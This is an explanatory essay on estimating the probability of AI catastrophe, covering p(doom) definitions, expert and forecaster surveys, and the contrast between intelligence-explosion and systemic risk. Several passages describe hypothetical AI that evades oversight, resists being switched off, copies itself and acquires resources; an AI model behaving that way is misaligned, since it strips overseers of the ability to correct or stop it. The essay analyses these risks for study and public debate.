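# Why the probability of AI catastrophe is hard to estimate, and whether the risk is complex or depends on an intelligence explosion

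## What does it mean to put a probability on AI catastrophe?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control over its own future. People who work on AI often estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, and their estimates range from well under 1% to above 90%. They have no agreed method for determining who is right. They also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Some fear an AI system that has rapidly improved itself far beyond human ability, while others expect the damage to come from the combined failures of many AI systems, companies and governments.

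These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both posts and called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

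Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), which complained that Coxon had given no proof and no examples on which regulators could act. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter to the prime minister calling for a multinational AI treaty, as the radio station Gaydio reported from Sky News. Some readers thought Hubinger's reply was a blunder, while others suspected it was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described this suspicion alongside the alarm. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic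 researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). A month earlier, he had told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that remark alongside Hinton's own range of 10% to 20%.

### Which event, by when, from what cause

Insiders call a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). The blogger Sean Goedecke dates the term to around 2010. It has never had a single meaning. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, complained that people in AI safety use "existential risk" for very different things, and he credited Hubinger for specifying "kill all humans". Lambert considers complete extinction too improbable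 to discuss, but he thinks the chance that AI causes disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure is worth debating, so his view on extinction alone would greatly understate the danger he sees.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic from existential risks by whether humanity could recover. It defines a risk as catastrophic if it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, over a wide area, but humanity could eventually recover, and as existential if recovery would be impossible. By this standard, a pandemic that killed a billion people might not be an existential catastrophe, while a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be one even if it killed far fewer.

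Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently consider extinction more probable than existential catastrophe. Groups of respondents sometimes break this kind of rule. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, describes a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. The figure was 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause, even though loss of control is only one way AI could produce such an outcome.

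The probability depends as much on the period as on the event. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, which run to 2036, but Axios introduced their posts together as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to about 1% a year and about 4% over four years. That conversion does not fit Hubinger's view. In a follow-up post, which appears in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence. On that view most of the danger comes after superintelligence arrives, so nobody can work out his figure for 2030 without knowing when he expects it. The choice of event also affects which period is relevant. If people lost control of AI in 2034 and died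 out in 2050, a forecast of loss of control by 2036 would be right, but a forecast of extinction by 2036 would be wrong.

The follow-up post also narrowed the cause, which some critics had guessed at. Hubinger's stated worry was about AI that does not exist yet. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, had supposed that Hubinger meant a kind of present-day system, one in which a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out, with hacking tools, few safety checks and no human watching for days. Newport thought that companies could simply stop building these. Hubinger did not say whether his 10% also covers people who use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Scribner lists such misuse beside loss of control as one of the two routes to catastrophe that experts generally fear.

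Hubinger also didn't say what he was assuming about policy. His figure might be an overall forecast that already allows for governments stepping in, or it might describe what happens if companies carry on as they are. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, did state a condition. He wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die, as Axios reported. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause mass harm that could kill millions between 2025 and 2030 on the current path, and got answers of around one in five for the worst categories of risk. That is a different event from Hubinger's, and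 his condition is unknown, so it would be a mistake to read one in five as double his estimate.

Two people can even agree on the event, the period and the number while disagreeing about nearly all the assumptions behind that number. Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does, a 20% chance of killing everyone in that time. A colleague thinks it has only a 12.5% chance of arriving but an 80% chance of killing everyone if it does. Leaving other dangers aside, both put the total risk at 10%. If superintelligence then arrives early in the period, the first will put the risk at 20% and the second at 80%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, so someone who believed 11% or someone who believed 80% could have written the post.

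### Frequencies, models and degrees of belief

People use the word "probability" for quantities that come from quite different places.

A probability is sometimes an observed frequency. If 6,000 of the 100,000 drivers in a city made an insurance claim last year, a driver picked at random had a 6% chance of having made one. Anyone with the same records will get the same 6%, though an insurer who uses it for next year must assume that next year will resemble last year.

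A probability can also be the output of a tested model. To forecast tomorrow's weather, meteorologists run a computer simulation of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions, and if it rains in 70 of 100 runs, they may announce a 70% chance of rain. Tomorrow happens only once, but forecasters can check the model by counting how often it rained on all the days for which the model gave a 70% chance. If the share is far from 70%, the model needs correcting.

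In other cases a probability is a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. A woman might think it 70% likely that her brother will accept a job in another city, without any data on similar people or a model of his behavior. She means roughly that she would consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if he accepts. Her credences must still follow some rules. Her probabilities that he accepts and that he doesn't must add up to 100%, and she should revise them if he starts looking at flats there. But the rules don't fix a starting point, so two people can follow them perfectly and begin at 1% and 90%. Only a large amount of shared evidence will reliably bring their estimates close together.

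Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected that nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, that no field has a record of predicting one, and that such figures come mostly from prior opinion and judgment. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic, by contrast, had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold accepts that numerical beliefs can help people compare and update their views, but he complains that the public hears "10%" from the head of a research team and assumes it is an expert measurement. He would rather AI researchers explained what could go wrong and left out the number.

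Gold is right about where the figure comes from, and Hinton concedes as much when he talks of guessing. But that may not be a reason for researchers to keep such figures to themselves. When Coxon writes that AI "could" kill everyone, one reader may assume a one-in-a-thousand chance and another a one-in-two chance. A number at least shows how strongly the speaker holds the belief, provided the speaker also says that the number expresses a belief.

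Axios compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It also observed that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. An aircraft maker would base its figure on crash records and component tests, so the comparison makes Hubinger's number seem more precise than it is. The comparison is more accurate about how people would respond to the risk, since most passengers would leave the aircraft even if its head of safety merely believed the chance of catastrophe was one in ten.

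### Two accounts of how a catastrophe could happen

In the follow-up, Hubinger named the cause as "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. Companies differ on how much the AI must do by itself. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some count any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others count only AI that pursues that goal with full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a strict definition, a system that can design and develop its own successor unaided, and Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point. Under the loose definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, when programmers first used one generation of models to write code for the next.

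Singularity-driven risk is the risk of a catastrophe that depends on an intelligence explosion, a very rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. The mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea in 1965. In this scenario, AI systems take over the research that produces better AI, and their successors do that research faster. The scenario ends with a superhuman system whose aims differ from those of its makers, and which can evade their oversight and resist being switched off. "Singularity" is an older name for the explosion. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists both terms, along with "fast takeoff", as names for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. Take-off is better kept separate, because it means only the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People usually call it fast if it lasts days to months and slow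 if it lasts years or more, and a slow take-off involves no explosion. Christiano long expected a gradual take-off, and Semafor reported that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Complex risk arises from interactions among many AI systems, people and institutions, and has no single cause. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single superhuman system. Grey and Segerie describe much the same thing as "systemic" risk, in which threats emerge that no single actor intended: power becomes concentrated among a few actors, AI-generated content makes it hard to tell truth from fiction, people forget how to do the tasks they have handed over to AI, and one infrastructure failure sets off others. Feedback can drive such changes, as when one company automates its decisions and its rivals must do the same to keep up. Thresholds can also drive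 them. For example, an electricity company may replace its engineers with AI one at a time and notice no problem until the software fails and too few people remain who can run the grid by hand. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms build up into an existential catastrophe, is another account of complex risk.

The two accounts do not cover every possibility. If a terrorist group used an AI model like today's to design a lethal pathogen, the deaths would not depend on an AI improving itself, and investigators could trace them to one deliberate act.

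### Speed, number of causes and suddenness

Debates about these accounts often conflate how fast AI improves with whether a catastrophe has one cause or many and whether it arrives suddenly. Fast progress doesn't have to lead to a sudden catastrophe with a single cause, and slow progress doesn't have to lead to a gradual decline with many causes.

In one future that Anthropic describes, AI systems do most of the work of developing AI, people still choose the direction of research, and a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic warns that governments or others could use such abilities to watch whole populations or to tailor manipulation to each individual. Suppose that dozens of governments, parties and companies buy tools for doing this. One ruler uses them to find dissidents. A party uses them to sway voters, and its opponents do the same. Newspapers lose their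 readers to machine-written material that suits each reader better. Over twenty years, citizens lose the ability to find out what those in power are doing and to remove them, and eventually nobody can restore it. AI progress in this scenario is extremely fast, but the catastrophe has many causes and develops slowly.

Small changes to the story give other combinations. If banks, hospitals and power stations all depended on the same few models, weaknesses that had accumulated over years could cause a collapse in an afternoon. A superintelligence that engineers built gradually over decades might still seize control in a day.

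Evidence about one of these questions therefore settles less about the others than people tend to assume. Lambert, in Interconnects, doubts that AI self-improvement will work nearly as well as researchers at the leading companies expect. Anyone who shares that doubt has good reason to lower their estimate of singularity-driven risk, but much less reason to lower their estimate of complex risk, because institutions can come to depend on AI, and lose the ability to do without it, at almost any pace of progress.

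## What estimates have experts and forecasters given?

Hubinger's figure is one person's opinion. Since 2016, researchers have also asked groups for a probability, including people who have published machine-learning papers, forecasters with proven records and people whose job is to reduce existential risk. The groups' median answers range from under 1% to 25%. Participants in two of the best-known studies, from 2022 and 2023, answered either shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 or within a year of its release, and they might answer differently now.

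### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and paid those who took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

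The team asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one of three versions at random, asking about future AI advances in general, AI advances within the next 100 years, or humans' inability to control future AI. The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10% respectively. These medians have the same inconsistency as those in the 2022 survey that Nolan described, but different people answered each version, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. People also favour round numbers, so a small difference in opinion between two groups can move the median from 5% to 10%.

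Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, even though the median estimate was 5%.

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016. Over the next seven years AI went from beating champions at the board game Go to writing essays and computer code, yet the median did not change. Perhaps nothing in those years changed the risk, or perhaps many people write 5% when they mean "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts considered a related concern, that people say 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of a per cent, and replied that such people would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a fair answer about people who have a tiny number in mind, but it doesn't address people who have no definite number in mind. The FAQ listed the results of the 2024 round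 as still to come.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, and respondents do not have to defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasts, tried a more demanding method between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest between 80 superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The 169 participants forecast alone at first and later in teams that mixed the two groups. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

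The Institute put some of the same questions to a separate sample of the public. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction:

| Group (2022) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| General public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

Participants also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. If we divide the extinction medians by these figures, both groups appear to have thought that roughly a fifth to a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. This method is crude, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe on that scale, and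 much less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction.

Estimates varied more within each group than between the groups. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and a couple went far lower. Their median of 3% therefore doesn't describe a shared view. With such a small sample, inviting a few different experts could have changed the median noticeably.

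The organisers hoped that months of argument would combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill in a common estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the groups did not converge. Their estimates differed by a factor of about eight, and neither group changed its mind much after learning that another credible group disagreed. The prizes could do little to help, because a forecaster who correctly predicted human extinction could not collect one.

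### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

Many of the tournament's 172 questions were about the near future, and by mid-2025 the Institute knew the answers to 38 of them. It could then check whether the people who forecast those events well gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with results on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The Institute also asked both groups when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of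 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

This is a weaker reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of risk than it appears on its own, because the superforecasters were just as accurate over the full set of questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology. Experts expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. In these cases the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

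The Institute then ranked participants by accuracy and compared their views on risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and concern about risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The test was weak, however. Only a handful of the 38 questions were about AI, and an overall score mixes them with questions on subjects such as carbon capture. Many of the others were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so always predicting "no change" did well, and individual forecasters failed to beat it. Someone who follows that rule can build a good record over three years and still miss the one event that matters. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

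### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

After the tournament, the Institute investigated the reasons for the disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify where they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's future.

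The sceptics and the concerned participants had eight weeks to read, forecast and argue. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so it is hard to attribute the sceptics' view to a lack of attention. Neither group had moved far towards the other by the end, when the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

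The participants also searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest candidates was a finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar organisation, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. A sceptic can accept that an AI can copy itself and still expect people to contain it, and a concerned person who learns that no AI could do so by 2030 may expect it in 2035 instead.

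The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause major declines in population, very low self-reported well-being or extinction. This suggests that few of the sceptics thought AI was harmless. They may have expected the harm to come later or to fall short of an existential catastrophe. Because the Institute changed both the period and the event, we can't tell how much each explanation contributed to the difference in their answers.

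Better questions might still narrow the gap. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about events that would make them revise their views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would change their own estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. The questions due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, but the study provides little evidence about whether opposing camps would end up agreeing.

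### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's probabilities as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the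 rapid one. The Institute summarises this as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 12% for much the same event by 2100. Comparing that figure with the panel's is not a safe guide to how opinion has changed, because the people are different and the earlier estimate was not conditional on the speed of progress. A panellist's overall estimate would depend on how likely they think each scenario is, and would lie between their slow and rapid figures, or near them if progress falls somewhere in the middle.

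In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after a smaller disaster. Some expected it to frighten governments into imposing protections before an AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Most panelists expected smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. The public's figure was 35%.

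The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about democracy in the world's ten largest economies, two of which, China and Russia, are authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040, which would still be far from a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

The 2026 figures also suggest that superforecasters are not always more cautious than experts. They gave a higher probability of a major AI-driven harm, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), they expected faster progress too. Their median date for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

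Other recent estimates are much higher. The 272 experts in the study that Axios reported rated 24 kinds of risk in a Delphi process, in which experts see the group's overall answers before answering again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents their ratings after three rounds in late 2025. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the psychologist Michael Noetel summarised the result as at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The LEAP experts gave 1% by 2030 even with rapid progress. Much of the difference probably comes from the studies' different thresholds for a catastrophe. An AI disaster that killed five million people would count in the Delphi study but would fall hundreds of millions of deaths short of the LEAP threshold. Another possible reason is that the Delphi panel consisted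 of specialists in AI risk.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable models. These policy views can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% may want to slow down because the loss would be so great, while another who puts it at 20% may oppose slowing down for fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

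Researchers gave the AI Impacts extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers and compared the results with the answers of 1,321 of the human researchers who had answered it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the main finding in its title. The results should not count as 241 further opinions, because developers train language models on much of the same human writing and then adjust how the models respond. The 10% may largely reflect what people have published about AI risk and what developers wanted their models to say about it.

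### How the wording changes the answer

AI researchers gave inconsistent forecasts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outdo humans at every task by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for the full automation of human labour until 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. Respondents may have thought of separate, well-defined tasks when they read one question and of whole professions, such as surgery or teaching, when they read the other. AI Impacts acknowledges that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across framings, which is one reason it asks similar questions in several ways.

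The format of an answer can affect estimates even more than the subject of the question. As part of the 2022 tournament project, the Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100. One group answered as a percentage, and its median was 5%. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its median was nearly a million times lower.

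AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, that nobody knows which format better captures people's real beliefs, and that AI researchers who have thought hard about the subject do not give lower numbers than those who haven't. These replies are reasonable for a survey of AI researchers, who are used to working with numbers, but the experiment makes any particular estimate of extinction risk from a survey of the public very hard to take at face value.

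Organisers can also make errors when they report the answers. LEAP asked its panel about scenarios for AI in 2030, but no official body will announce which scenario came true. The Institute therefore had its experts predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute first published as a plain probability of rapid progress. It corrected the text after criticism from a blogger who writes as titotal, as readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted. Two experts with very different expectations about AI could both answer 23%, one because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", the other because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will.

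Instead of asking for probabilities, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that existential danger is not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still answer "misinformation", because misinformation is already happening. Asking for a probability makes researchers consider a risk they might never have raised themselves.

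### Who answers, and who doesn't

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, they make up about 7.5% of those invited, and the views of the 85% who didn't respond are unknown. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have favoured an alarmist view, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how its questions were framed. If many sceptics also declined, the published medians are too high.

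AI Impacts has evidence that this bias is small. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Only 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about those effects also gave a median estimate of 5%.

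This last result makes it unlikely that a committed minority produced the 5% figure, but it also gives us less reason to treat the figure as expert opinion. If researchers who have hardly thought about the question give the same answer as the whole sample, the figure reflects little careful study of how a catastrophe might happen.

Some of the bias lowered the estimate instead, because researchers who earned their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted.

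Selection was probably stronger in the tournament, where 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore come from their social circles. Selection is strongest among people who have made existential risk their career. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security agreed to share their answers, and their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. These people have probably spent more time on the question than anyone else, but most people who think the danger is negligible would never choose such work, so the summit's median would be high even if years of study had changed nobody's mind.

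No comparable survey of committed sceptics exists, and many of them refuse to give a number. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has said only that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. Lists of public p(doom) figures therefore tend to leave out the people whose estimates would be lowest.

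## Why do the usual ways of estimating a probability fail here?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an expert who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 20% both lack a good basis for their numbers. A forecaster can count similar events in the past, calculate the risk from a theory, or ask people to trust a personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these methods works for human extinction from AI, and that governments should not restrict AI development based on the resulting estimates.

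They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to one-off events. But they object to basing policy on such a probability without justifying it. A tipster at a racecourse can name odds without giving reasons, because anyone may ignore them. A government that stops a company from releasing an AI model can't rely on an expert's hunch, because it owes the company reasons that the company could reasonably accept.

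### Counting past cases

Most everyday risk estimates depend on a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to work out how often an event happens. Forecasters always have some choice about which cases to include. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of drivers might change an estimate of car-accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gives the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. A forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency, and each comparison could have given a different frequency.

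People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander gives two other comparisons that lead to opposite answers. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and the older one has always disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100%. Both comparisons are weak, because earlier inventions couldn't make their own plans and no earlier species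 designed its successor. People will mostly choose between them based on what they already believe about AI.

Even a long and relevant record may not be enough for a reliable estimate. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes terrorism as close to an ideal case. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. titotal extended the pattern to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction within 50 years. But the pattern had held across only about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the estimate and required extending it across another seven. A very slight deviation from the pattern would make the answer a thousand times smaller,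 and the rate at which deadlier attacks become rarer had itself changed a good deal over the 50 years. A similar record of deaths from AI would contain far fewer cases, and it would describe today's systems, while most of the worry is about later ones.

### Calculating from a theory

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids even though nobody has seen a catastrophic impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and use the relationship between size and frequency to work out how often much larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact must be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests around the world. The method works because asteroids obey the same physical laws whatever their size.

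Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then making assumptions about how much a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates. Even if they were correct, we couldn't tell from them whether people could control the AI.

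A mathematical model can also make guesses look more solid than they are. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) gives the example of World3, the computer simulation behind the 1970s book *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that population growth would lead to environmental collapse. Recht thinks the charts and simulations gave such warnings an "illusory objectivity", and he accuses people who predict an AI catastrophe of presenting their warnings the same way. His comparison is a good reason to examine the assumptions in any model of AI risk, including models that multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, but a bad forecast about population is not evidence that AI is safe.

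A reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out another difference between AI and asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to stop it, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Two forecasters may therefore assume quite different amounts of safety work when they estimate the risk from AI, and neither may realise it.

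### Trusting a good judge

A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory can still point to a good record. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and hundreds of completed forecasts are enough to check this. A forecast of human extinction can't be part of such a record, so the forecaster's skill would have to carry over from other subjects, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Distance in time is also a problem. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) notes that superforecasters did significantly worse when they had to look more than 12 months ahead.

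Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't tell from an ordinary forecasting record whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% confident that the better forecaster would get the better score. Under the Brier score, another common method, each would have to make around a trillion.

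Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which events they get adds a lot of noise. If they answered the same questions, only about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. If a forecaster gives each of a thousand events a 1% chance, about ten should happen, but probably none will if the true chances are one in a million. Organisers could therefore catch a forecaster who habitually exaggerates the chances of rare events. They still wouldn't know whether a forecaster who does well on rare floods and bankruptcies is also right about AI.

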